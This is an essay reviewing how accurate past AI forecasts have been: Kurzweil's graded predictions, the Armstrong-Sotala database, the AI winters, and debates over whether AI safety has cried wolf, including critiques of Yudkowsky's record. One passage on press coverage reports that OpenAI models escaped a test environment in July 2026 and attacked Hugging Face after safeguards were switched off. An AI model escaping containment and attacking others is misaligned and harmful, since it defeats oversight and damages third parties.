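Hans Moravec based his dates on hardware. In *Mind Children* he estimated that a humanlike computer would need to perform ten trillion operations a second, and he extended the trend in prices to predict that this speed would cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030. Computers met both targets early, but the supercomputers of 2010 did not have humanlike abilities. This supports David Chalmers's view that the main obstacle was software.

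Online lists of failed predictions often omit such details. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, marks Vinge's forecast as failed because he wrote "within thirty years" in 1993. A strict grader could fail that sentence, but the same essay also gave the window that ends in 2030. The website also lists Kurzweil as predicting that by 2019 computers would routinely pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. But the Kurzweil predictions that the software engineer Dan Luu graded include one that experts in 2019 would still dismiss the possibility of any computer passing.

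Language models can already pass for people in short text conversations. In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass a much stricter test by 2029, the date he had predicted. Each judge in that test questions every candidate for two hours. A pass by the deadline now looks achievable.

Whether Vinge's forecast was accurate may depend on what counts as superhuman intelligence. By December 2026, AI systems had solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. They often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but they also failed at many shorter tasks. If Vinge meant a machine better than people at nearly everything, his forecast has about four years left to come true.

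It is too early to judge Kurzweil's prediction for 2045, and it may be difficult to judge even then. He expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

### The database of AI predictions

The Singularity Institute commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for predictions about AI, because a few famous quotations may not represent what most people in a field believed. They found 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed those 95 in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Armstrong worked at Nick Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Sotala at the Singularity Institute, so this unflattering study came from inside AI safety.

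Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single date. He took the midpoint of a range, or the year to which someone gave a 50% chance. He had to interpret phrases such as "within thirty years", which could mean a range or only its end. Predictions fifty years apart were common. About a third of the 95 predictions (34) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made.

Predicting human-level AI in about twenty years is convenient because the date is close enough to make the predictor's work seem important, but too distant for anyone to prove them wrong during their career. A related suspicion, the Maes-Garreau law, is that people predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala tested this on 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the predictor would live. Only 12 of the dates (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's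 expected death.

*MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a re-analysis by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reached the same conclusion by a different method. If hope of rescue had shaped the predictions, older predictors should have expected a shorter wait, but the correlation between age and expected wait was −0.017, practically zero.

Armstrong and Sotala's most damaging finding was that experts and non-experts predicted much the same dates. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) traced this to a misread spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala both agreed. The spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert, and they had apparently used one that recorded how each person reached a prediction. In that column, "expert authority" meant relying on expert intuition without giving further reasons. The journalist Darrach therefore counted as an expert, while Good, Moravec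 and Kurzweil counted as experts when they gave no further reasons and as non-experts when they did.

Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, sorted people by occupation and found differences between the groups. Armstrong calculated the shares in the following table, and AI Impacts calculated the median dates. Each median is for the year by which people thought human-level AI was more likely than not to exist.

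| Group | Share predicting AI in 10 to 25 years | Share predicting more than 75 years | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The samples are small, with only six futurists and six "others" since 2000. The differences also don't show that the AGI researchers knew more. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* points out that if only the most optimistic people enter a field, its members will be too optimistic on average even if nobody was biased. That was a good reason to discount the AGI researchers' dates in 2012, but in late 2026 those dates look more realistic than the median of 2101 from people outside the field, although all four medians still lie in the future.

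AI Impacts also cleaned the data by removing duplicates, summaries of surveys, and repeated predictions by one person within ten years, and by adding a few missing predictions, which left 65. People writing before 2000 expected to wait about as long for human-level machines as people writing later. But all six predictions from before 1980 gave waits shorter than the median of 30 years. The chance of that happening by luck is (½)⁶, or about 1.6%.

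Those six may not represent the researchers of their time. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares them with a survey of 63 researchers that Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, published in 1973. The median answer was fifty years, or the early 2020s. The survey seems to have offered no option between twenty and fifty years, so the figure is rough, but it still suggests that Simon and Minsky were much more optimistic than their colleagues. More recent public statements also predict dates about a decade earlier than survey answers from similar people, perhaps because people with exciting views are keener to publish them.

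Another of Armstrong and Sotala's arguments has a statistical flaw. They found that 15 predictions which had already failed were spread over about the same distances as the rest, and inferred that the newer ones probably had the same faults. But short predictions fail sooner. For example:

In a hypothetical example, one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty, in each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000. If there is still no AI by the end of 2010, six of the nine predictions have failed: all three ten-year ones, two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. Ten-year predictions make up half of the failures but only a third of all the predictions.

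Failed predictions should therefore have shorter time horizons than the full set, even if people never change how they predict. If the two sets have similar time horizons, as they did here, the newer predictions must differ from the older ones.

Forecasters kept predicting that human-level AI was twenty or thirty years away, which counts against them because it suggests that they weren't responding to what happened in AI. But AI Impacts notes that a reasonable person might also predict the same wait every time. Someone who thinks AI has a 3% chance of arriving in any year will always put the even-odds date about 23 years ahead, since 0.97²³ is roughly one half.

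Armstrong and Sotala had a more general reason to distrust the dates. People learn to judge well when they get quick feedback, and nobody predicting human-level AI had ever seen it arrive. They also distinguished progress through sustained effort, which project managers forecast fairly well, from progress that needs new ideas. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem from 1859, because nobody could sensibly predict when it would be solved.

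AI's founders underestimated how hard its problems were, despite their expertise. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name. The organisers, leading computer scientists and mathematicians with a careful plan, thought that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. Computers already did calculations that only very able people could do, so the organisers had little reason to suspect that understanding English would be much harder.

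The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had no background in AI, but in 1965 he correctly predicted that the optimism would fade and that computers would have trouble with ambiguity and context. But he went too far in concluding that nobody could do anything directly towards building intelligent machines and that the long-term hope lay in non-digital ones. Trusting the AI researchers over Dreyfus in 1965 would have been a reasonable mistake, though anyone who kept trusting Dreyfus would eventually have been wrong too.

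### Grading Kurzweil

Kurzweil made enough dated predictions for graders to calculate a score. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described the years 2009 and 2019 in detail. Armstrong and colleagues broke its predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and gave them to nine volunteers in random order. Anything that had come true by 2011 counted as true. The volunteers made 531 assessments:

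| Verdict | Share of assessments |
|---|---|
| True | 27% |
| Weakly true | 15% |
| Weakly false | 14% |
| False | 32% |
| Could not classify | 11% |

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil rated himself much higher, counting 127 of 147 predictions for 2009 (86%) as correct or essentially correct, including some that were a year or two early. Armstrong and colleagues thought a score of 42% true or weakly true was impressive for such specific claims. They were less impressed by his self-assessment, which suggested that he was not learning from his errors. They advised paying more attention to his model of exponential trends in computing than to his personal judgement.

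In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, assessed by 34 volunteers. Kurzweil did considerably worse this time. The volunteers rated 52% of the predictions false, and false and weakly false ratings together outnumbered true and weakly true ones by almost three to one.

Luu graded a different list, which Wikipedia had compiled and one of Kurzweil's business partners had cited as proof of the 86%. He marked 4 of 59 predictions correct, or 7%. Luu held Kurzweil to the exact wording, so a prediction with several parts failed if any part did. Kurzweil expected "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" to be in wide use by 2019. Neural networks were, but Luu marked the prediction wrong because it also required genetic algorithms to be. The volunteers could call such a statement weakly true. The strict rule makes sense for someone relying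 on the whole prediction, but it gives Kurzweil no credit for being right about the more important half.

Some of Luu's other criticisms are harder to answer. The few correct predictions were mostly safe ones, such as continued economic growth. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year. By 2016 he had changed the date to 2029, a delay of 18 years in the 15 years since his original prediction. He has kept 2029 as the date for the Turing test, so that prediction is a better test of his method.

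Luu also objected to how Armstrong had added up the votes for 2019. Volunteers could skip statements, so Luu thought the totals were meaningless and preferred to average the scores for each prediction. But the volunteers skipped few statements, making 3,078 of a possible 3,570 assessments (86%). Kurzweil's record for 2019 is poor by either method, though averaging lowers both the true and false shares because it pulls predictions on which people disagree towards the middle. The share counted as true falls from 12% of the votes to 3% of the predictions (3 of 105), and the share counted as false falls from 52% to 30% (32 of 105).

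### Karnofsky and Luu on futurists

In June 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, defended the record of past futurists. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics had asked why anyone should trust such forecasts when earlier ones had been so poor.

Karnofsky responded in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* by examining predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they are called the genre's "Big Three". They were famous for their stories, so he wasn't selecting people known for having been right. The consultancy Arb Research collected about a third of their non-fiction and scored the predictions it found. Karnofsky used those that looked at least 30 years ahead and left out any that were ambiguous or near misses. The last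 column shows the results if the ambiguous predictions and near misses count as wrong.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's score | Score if those count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov, who predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and a manned expedition would be in preparation. Karnofsky thought Heinlein's record was bad, with only one of his 17 difficult predictions right. Overall, he called the three writers mediocre but not hopeless, and put Kurzweil between "mediocre" and "fine".

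Luu published the opposite verdict by September of that year. He took his sample from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Only three had made enough precise predictions for a percentage score: Kurzweil with 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku with 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon with 10%. Others had made predictions that were too vague to score or too far ahead to judge. In 2026, Luu repeated his verdict on futurists in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, which also found serious faults in the reasoning of a well-known critic of AI.

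Near misses explain only a little of the gap between accuracy rates of 3–10% and 32–47%. Luu complained that Karnofsky had dropped them instead of counting them as wrong. But counting every ambiguous case as wrong lowers the three writers' combined accuracy only from 44% to 37%.

Luu's stricter view of what counts as a prediction makes more difference. Arb gave credit for a statement that something "may well" happen, which Luu would have thrown out because nothing could prove it false. It also gave credit for a passage that only asked questions about computers in sport. Luu would have marked several other successes wrong because events did not match their wording. But he accepted that the writers would still score well above his futurists after some of these corrections, so the choice of people also matters. His futurists, who came from Wikipedia, were largely people who promoted a bold vision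 of the future, while many of Clarke's correct predictions were that progress would be unexciting.

Neither Karnofsky nor Arb had a good measure of how difficult the predictions were. A score of 45% is excellent if the predictions were surprising but terrible if they were obvious. Karnofsky admitted that he had no clear benchmark and asked readers to look at the examples. Arb rated each prediction for difficulty, but its scorers had to guess how obvious the prediction had seemed decades earlier.

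Karnofsky and Luu also wanted different things from a forecaster. Karnofsky asked whether people could say non-obvious things about the distant future that often turned out right. He was less concerned about overconfidence, which he thought had been normal at the time. Another of his examples was *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. About 45% of its forecasts came true. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser read Kahn and Wiener as claiming 90 to 95% confidence and judged them grossly overconfident. Luu wanted predictions that people could rely on, and by that standard Kahn and Wiener failed too.

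Most of these predictions concerned phones, rockets and household gadgets, so they are only indirect evidence about AI forecasts. Karnofsky said that even forecasts as poor as Heinlein's would justify taking the possibility of a pivotal century seriously. He expected current forecasts to be better because the forecasters had spent thousands of hours on them, trained their calibration and stated probabilities.

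Luu replied that these habits help only if the probabilities come from real knowledge of the subject. The people he found most accurate, such as Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, knew their field deeply, but he had picked them from memory because he already thought they had done well.

Luu's example of the problem was a report from Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky summarised it as giving about a 50% chance by 2055 of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. According to Luu, the probability in the report's model ranged from 34% if computing stopped getting cheaper to 88% if it became free, and the estimate of future prices did not come from an expert on chips. That is a good reason to distrust the precision of the 50%, but not to expect transformative AI later than the report did, because a poor estimate of computing costs could be wrong in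 either direction.

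## How did failed and exaggerated forecasts affect the reputation of AI safety?

Failed forecasts damaged AI safety's reputation, but much of the damage came from forecasts made before the field existed. Between the 1950s and the 1980s, AI researchers publicly promised a lot about what their programs would soon do. Funding collapsed twice when the results fell short, and many researchers came to fear that talking about human-level machines would hurt their credibility. They had little patience for the singularity writers who warned about such machines in the 1990s and 2000s. Recent critics accuse AI safety of crying wolf, though several of the predictions they cite as failures came from people outside the field or had no deadline.

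### How the AI winters made researchers wary

In 1965, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus predicted that the early optimism about AI would fade. According to Brey (2001), the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, hired Dreyfus through his brother, who worked there, to evaluate its AI programme, led by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) described a recurrent pattern of early, dramatic success followed by sudden difficulties.

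Dreyfus also showed how claims grew as people repeated them. In 1958 Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw described a chess program that they had not finished debugging but thought was "good in the opening". A year later Norbert Wiener, who was usually cautious, told a philosophy conference that chess machines could answer the moves of a master game correctly until some point in the middle game. In October 1960 a ten-year-old beginner beat the program in 35 moves. Dreyfus complained that its makers kept quiet about such results, and that Simon's next article on chess gave the impression that a computer champion was close.

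Newell and Simon attacked the report vigorously. In 1967 a newer chess program beat Dreyfus, and AI researchers held the defeat against him for years, although he had written only that no program could yet play amateur chess. Each side was already using the other's predictions, real or supposed, to discredit it.

Funders noticed the gap between promises and results. Five American government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation by the time Dreyfus wrote. In 1966 a government advisory committee concluded that useful machine translation was not in sight, and most of the funding stopped.

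In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI as an outsider. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and the council published his report, *Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill, 1972), in 1973. He divided the field into automation, computer models of the nervous system, and a "bridge" between them that consisted mainly of building robots. He found respectable but disappointing progress in the first two, and doubted that there were good reasons to fund the bridge.

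Lighthill wrote that most researchers admitted they were disappointed. He added that some people had publicly claimed far more than most of the field expected, and that the "lamentable failure of such inflated predictions" embarrassed everyone else. Donald Michie's 1973 survey also suggests that the boldest promises came from a few enthusiasts, but the whole field suffered when those promises failed.

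The council then cut its support for AI at most British universities. The American defence research agency also made cuts in 1974, partly out of disappointment and partly because Congress had begun requiring military research to have a direct military use. A second collapse came in the late 1980s, when companies found that expert systems, programs that imitate specialists by following hand-written rules, cost too much to maintain. Researchers call these periods "AI winters". In 2005 the journalist John Markoff reported in the *New York Times* that, at the low point, some computer scientists had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of looking like "wild-eyed dreamers".

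People who warn of harm from AI share a premise with those who were punished in the AI winters for promising benefits. Both assume that machines with human-level intelligence are possible and perhaps not far off. A researcher who had learned to avoid that premise when applying for grants was unlikely to welcome it from people outside the field.

### How scientists received the singularity writers

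In his 2003 book *Our Final Century*, Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, placed Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe". He also compared belief in the singularity to some Christians' belief in the Rapture. None of the dates the two men had given for superhuman machines had passed by then, so Rees can't have been reacting to missed dates. Burden et al. call his scepticism reasonable because the singularity writers had neither a formal theory nor observations to support such large claims.

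Rees took the dangers of technology seriously. In the same book he gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century, and in 2012 he co-founded a Cambridge centre to study existential risks, including those from AI.

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel of AI researchers on long-term AI futures. Its members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed safety rules for genetic engineering in 1975. Most were sceptical of I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. They suggested that researchers explain to the public why such radical outcomes were unlikely. Horvitz told Markoff that some technologists' ideas resonated with people in the same way as the Rapture.

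The panel's reassurance was itself a forecast, made without a date or a probability. But its members still wanted more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, to avoid unexpected outcomes. Six years later, the Future of Life Institute's open letter won wide support for similar work. Established researchers were apparently willing to discuss the control of AI systems if nobody tied the subject to a singularity.

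Holden Karnofsky's critique of the Singularity Institute, published on LessWrong in May 2012, was much more detailed. Karnofsky, who then ran GiveWell, explained why he would not recommend the institute to donors and raised three objections to its argument. First, he thought that an AI built to maximise a supposedly friendly goal would be extremely dangerous even if experts had checked the design, because any mistake could be fatal. Second, he argued that the institute had neglected the difference between an agent, which acts on its own conclusions, and a tool, which only reports them. Google Maps, for example, is a tool because it works out a route but leaves the driving to the user. Third, he thought the institute's scenario was less likely than it looked because it required many separate things to be true. For example, a scenario with five independent steps, each 70% likely, has only a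 17% chance (0.7⁵).

Karnofsky also doubted the organisation itself because it had few endorsements from impressive people, rarely tested its ideas in ways that could show it was wrong, and believed its staff to be unusually rational without achievements to match. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, accepted many of the organisational criticisms. Karnofsky was bothered that the institute had no successes that outsiders could check, but missed dates were not among his main complaints.

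The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013, though some histories give the year as 2012. The institute said it had agreed to change its name when it sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University, so that people would stop confusing the two organisations. The new name may also have helped with academics, but it is poor evidence that failed forecasts or the reputation of the word "singularity" had forced the institute to rebrand.

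In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu, said that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. His comparison became one of the best-known dismissals of AI safety. It works only if the danger is far off, since overpopulation on Mars would be a real problem if millions of people were about to move there. Stuart Russell replied that a better comparison was a plan to send humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Ng gave no date, but he was implicitly forecasting a long timeline, and rapid progress in AI since then has weakened his argument.

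### GPT-2 and the pause letter

Critics often cite GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced in February 2019, as AI safety's first false alarm. OpenAI published a small version and held back the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Headlines reported that OpenAI thought the full model might be too dangerous to release.

OpenAI's announcement was more modest. It warned of misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing, but mentioned nothing like extinction or loss of control. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment, said it was unsure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

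OpenAI had warned that people might misuse GPT-2, but there was no noticeable misuse over the next nine months. This is mild evidence against its judgement about that model. Later models made it cheap to produce spam and propaganda, so the general worry was sound. The episode provides almost no evidence about the accuracy of catastrophe forecasts. But it linked the phrase "too dangerous to release" to people who later made stronger warnings, including Dario Amodei, a co-author of the GPT-2 paper who now runs Anthropic.

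The open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023 has been remembered in a similar way. Its signatories asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They asked whether people should build minds that might eventually outnumber and replace them, and wanted time to agree on safety rules. No company paused and no disaster followed, but the signatories had not predicted a disaster by any date.

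The letter also drew objections unrelated to failed predictions. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, known for their work on the present harms of language models, said it fed hype about AI and distracted from those harms. Elon Musk signed it while setting up his own AI company, which made it easier to suspect commercial motives.

### Crying wolf in the White House

In August 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, brought the failed-forecast argument close to official opinion when he wrote, "Doomer narratives were wrong." Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted and endorsed his post. Sacks said the doomers had predicted a rapid takeoff, in which the leading model would improve itself and leave all the others behind. Instead, he said, the leading models performed similarly, companies kept overtaking one another, and different models were becoming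 good at different things.

This is a better argument than most versions of the charge, because Sacks named a prediction and compared it with events. The evidence counts against anyone who expected one project to pull far ahead early. It is much weaker evidence about what happens once AI systems can do most of the work of improving themselves, since companies could keep overtaking one another until then and stop afterwards. Not every pessimist expected a sudden takeoff, either. Paul Christiano had described a disaster that arrives gradually and involves many companies. Sacks also wrote that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) added that early leaders in technology have often lost to companies that did not yet exist, as when Google took over internet search.

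Sacks soon turned from criticizing pessimists' predictions to questioning their motives, which he could do even if no forecast had failed. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that by November 2025 Sacks was blaming hostility to AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex". In September 2026, he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that a new wave of warnings was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the elections and to competition from open-source AI, according to Basu (2026) in *I am the Hoax Buster*.

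That wave began on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly agreed with him. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a post in which Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Four days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei called for AI development to slow down, and Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed.

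President Donald Trump answered that "negative forces" were raising "things that won't happen" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). The next day he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he also suggested the people who wanted guardrails on AI had warned about climate change, which he calls a hoax too. This is a kind of argument from track record, in which people who raised a false alarm before are probably raising another. It fails because climate change is real. Trump did not point to any failed forecast about AI.

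By early November Trump was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not put the United States far behind China. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) describes this as some openness to safeguards, though what kind is unclear. The midterm elections, in which AI had been an issue, fell between the two sets of remarks. The forecasting record does not appear to have influenced either set.

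### The press and the extinction warnings

Some journalists also treated the Anthropic warnings as another failed prophecy. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) accepted that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, but thought Hubinger's estimate was "plucked out of thin air". According to the article's subheading, most predictions by people in AI have been wrong, and working in the industry makes someone a less reliable commentator. Ball's examples of hype include a forecast by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that AI could end all disease in about a decade, but that period has not yet ended.

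Ball's complaint about the missing reasoning is stronger. Readers cannot check a bare "above 10%". Coxon's main example on television was an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that engineers had switched off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the models a route to the internet. Mitchell blames OpenAI's security, but that does not make the models' behaviour harmless, because careless engineers are among the things AI safety researchers worry about.

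The fullest version of the accusation of crying wolf appeared in October on the website of Pull the Plug, a British campaign against AI. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) lists Bill Gates's promise in 2004 to end spam within two years, Mark Zuckerberg's plans for the metaverse, and Musk's claim fifteen years ago that a man would walk on Mars within ten. These are company leaders' optimistic forecasts about their own products and projects. They are good reasons to doubt such leaders' next optimistic forecast, but weak evidence of how accurate safety researchers are.

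Jones also says that earlier warnings about jobs and "unimaginable risks" have not come to pass. For the second, he links to a news report about a May 2023 statement in which AI scientists and executives asked governments to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority. The statement did not specify when extinction might happen, so no deadline has passed. Jones himself thinks that rogue AI could build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, but he objects to exaggeration, round numbers and companies that profit from both.

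Even well-calibrated warnings often look like false alarms. If someone correctly gives each of ten independent dangers a 10% chance of happening, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of them happens and all ten warnings seem mistaken.

### How much of the poor reputation came from failed forecasts?

False alarms can make people ignore warnings. In a 2009 study of American tornadoes, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. But those warnings came from one weather service and concerned one kind of event, expected within minutes or hours, so the public can learn how reliable they are. Warnings about AI come from many people who disagree with one another, and most have no deadline.

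AI safety's reputation among academics has improved, even though early predictions such as Simon's and Good's are still wrong. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, as saying that until quite recently most academics saw alignment as "very fringe". It is now a popular subject in computer science departments, and applications to one leading training programme have grown about twentyfold in three years. AI systems also became much more capable, which suggests that academics had dismissed the warnings mainly because human-level AI seemed remote, rather than because earlier forecasts had failed. The AI winters helped to create that impression, so failed forecasts still deserve part of the blame for the field's poor reputation.

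AI safety's reputation also suffered from a lack of credentials and isolation from the rest of science, which better forecasts would not have fixed. Many safety researchers publish on LessWrong and similar forums instead of in peer-reviewed venues. When Krueger asked some of them why, their answers included "We don't know how to write ML papers." Much of the field shares friends, colleagues and a small set of funders, and outsiders suspect groupthink. Transformer has a stake in this too, because its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024.

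Commercial interest explains much of the more recent distrust. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful also advertises its power, and regulation may hurt its smaller rivals more. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 59% of American adults and 55% of AI experts had little or no confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly. The suspicion of commercial motives is less plausible for some warnings, such as Hubinger's admission that his employer had no plan for its most serious problem, which would be unlikely to help sell software.

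Critics also object to the way safety researchers talk. Jones finds their warnings hysterical, while the blogger Alex Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, finds them too calm. He thinks most people would be terrified if they believed there was a substantial chance of extinction, so they doubt anyone who announces it in careful, clinical language. On this view, an excellent forecasting record would help only a little, because listeners doubt that the speaker believes the warning.

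Surveys have not settled how much each cause matters, and none seems to have asked whether failed predictions are why people distrust AI safety. In Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, a central idea in AI safety, and the experts who worried least about catastrophe tended to know least about such concepts. Some may have ignored the arguments because of the field's reputation, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about the subject.

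There is better evidence on the complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested it in three experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025. People who read about existential risks from AI became more worried about catastrophe but remained just as concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. They generally worried more about those harms than about extinction.

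## What does the dispute over Eliezer Yudkowsky's track record show?

Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster is mixed. Two technologies he expected by about 2010 did not arrive, and his 2008 picture of a small team building superhuman AI with little computing power now looks wrong. But he saw that advanced AI would matter long before most people did, and he came out ahead in a public wager about how soon it would excel at mathematics. His critics and defenders disagree about how much this record should affect confidence in his current view that building superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone.

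The dispute intensified in 2022, after Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity", an essay in which he put humanity's chance of survival close to zero. Ben Garfinkel replied that June in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He thought many readers, especially newcomers, were becoming more frightened than they needed to be because they deferred to Yudkowsky's views. Garfinkel argued that people should trust Yudkowsky's risk estimates no more than those of anyone else who was smart and had thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel himself put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage.

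### Garfinkel's case

Garfinkel gave six examples, but regarded only the first two as fairly clear failures. In an essay last updated in 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology, machinery that would build things atom by atom, would arrive "no later than 2010." Nothing like it existed by then. He thought people were virtually certain to misuse the technology and that it could destroy the planet, so he wanted superintelligence to arrive first. According to Garfinkel, this race was a large part of the reason for founding the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky's date was for the technology, not for extinction, which he thought a superintelligence might prevent.

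The second failure concerned AI itself. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected his institute's AI to "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute announced a new programming language for the purpose, Flare, and promised it would solve problems no other language realistically could, but little came of it. As late as 2005, Yudkowsky thought his latest theory might allow a few brilliant programmers to build the AI. Garfinkel knew of no promising later work that built on these designs.

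Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected in the comments that quoting a twenty-year-old's views on nanotechnology was like digging up someone's old school essays. He pointed out that Yudkowsky had called the AI dates "only a guess" and had since disowned everything he wrote before roughly 2002. Garfinkel had mentioned Yudkowsky's age twice, but thought the example still mattered because Yudkowsky had thought hard about nanotechnology and organised his working life around the danger. The prediction also closely resembled his later one about AI, in that both times he was far more confident than most people that a new technology would soon kill everyone.

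A forecast stays on a forecaster's record even if they later disown it, though learning from it would be a good reason to trust them more. Yudkowsky's essays about his early mistakes mostly explain why he took so long to fear AI. Garfinkel could not find one in which Yudkowsky asked what his failed nanotechnology forecast implied for his forecasts about AI. Habryka found a passage that he read as a frank admission of error, but he conceded that the passage was obscure.

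Garfinkel's other examples, including the 2008 debate with Robin Hanson discussed below, are more open to dispute. One is that Yudkowsky treated the early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive. Yudkowsky recalled that he put the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s, when, in Garfinkel's view, the arguments still had large gaps. In particular, they relied on a very sudden takeoff, which many researchers have since doubted. Habryka thought 50% was too low, if anything. He also argued that AI going from human level to far beyond it would be about as dangerous over four years as over a week. Garfinkel acknowledged that this example counts against Yudkowsky only for people who already think the arguments had large gaps.

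The same is true of "coherence arguments", which Yudkowsky put at the centre of a 2016 introduction to AI risk. Suppose an agent would pay to swap A for B, B for C, and C for A. A trader could then take its money forever. A very capable AI should avoid such losses, so it should act as if maximising some consistent measure of value. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, had objected that any behaviour maximises some such measure, even that of a robot that only twitches. The mathematics alone therefore does not imply that an AI will seek power. Habryka replied that Yudkowsky had never relied on the mathematics alone and that economic competition would also push AI systems in this direction. Garfinkel later said he might drop the example.

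Finally, Garfinkel complained that Yudkowsky had not acknowledged his mixed record. Habryka answered that Yudkowsky still believed the disputed claims, so apologising for them would be dishonest.

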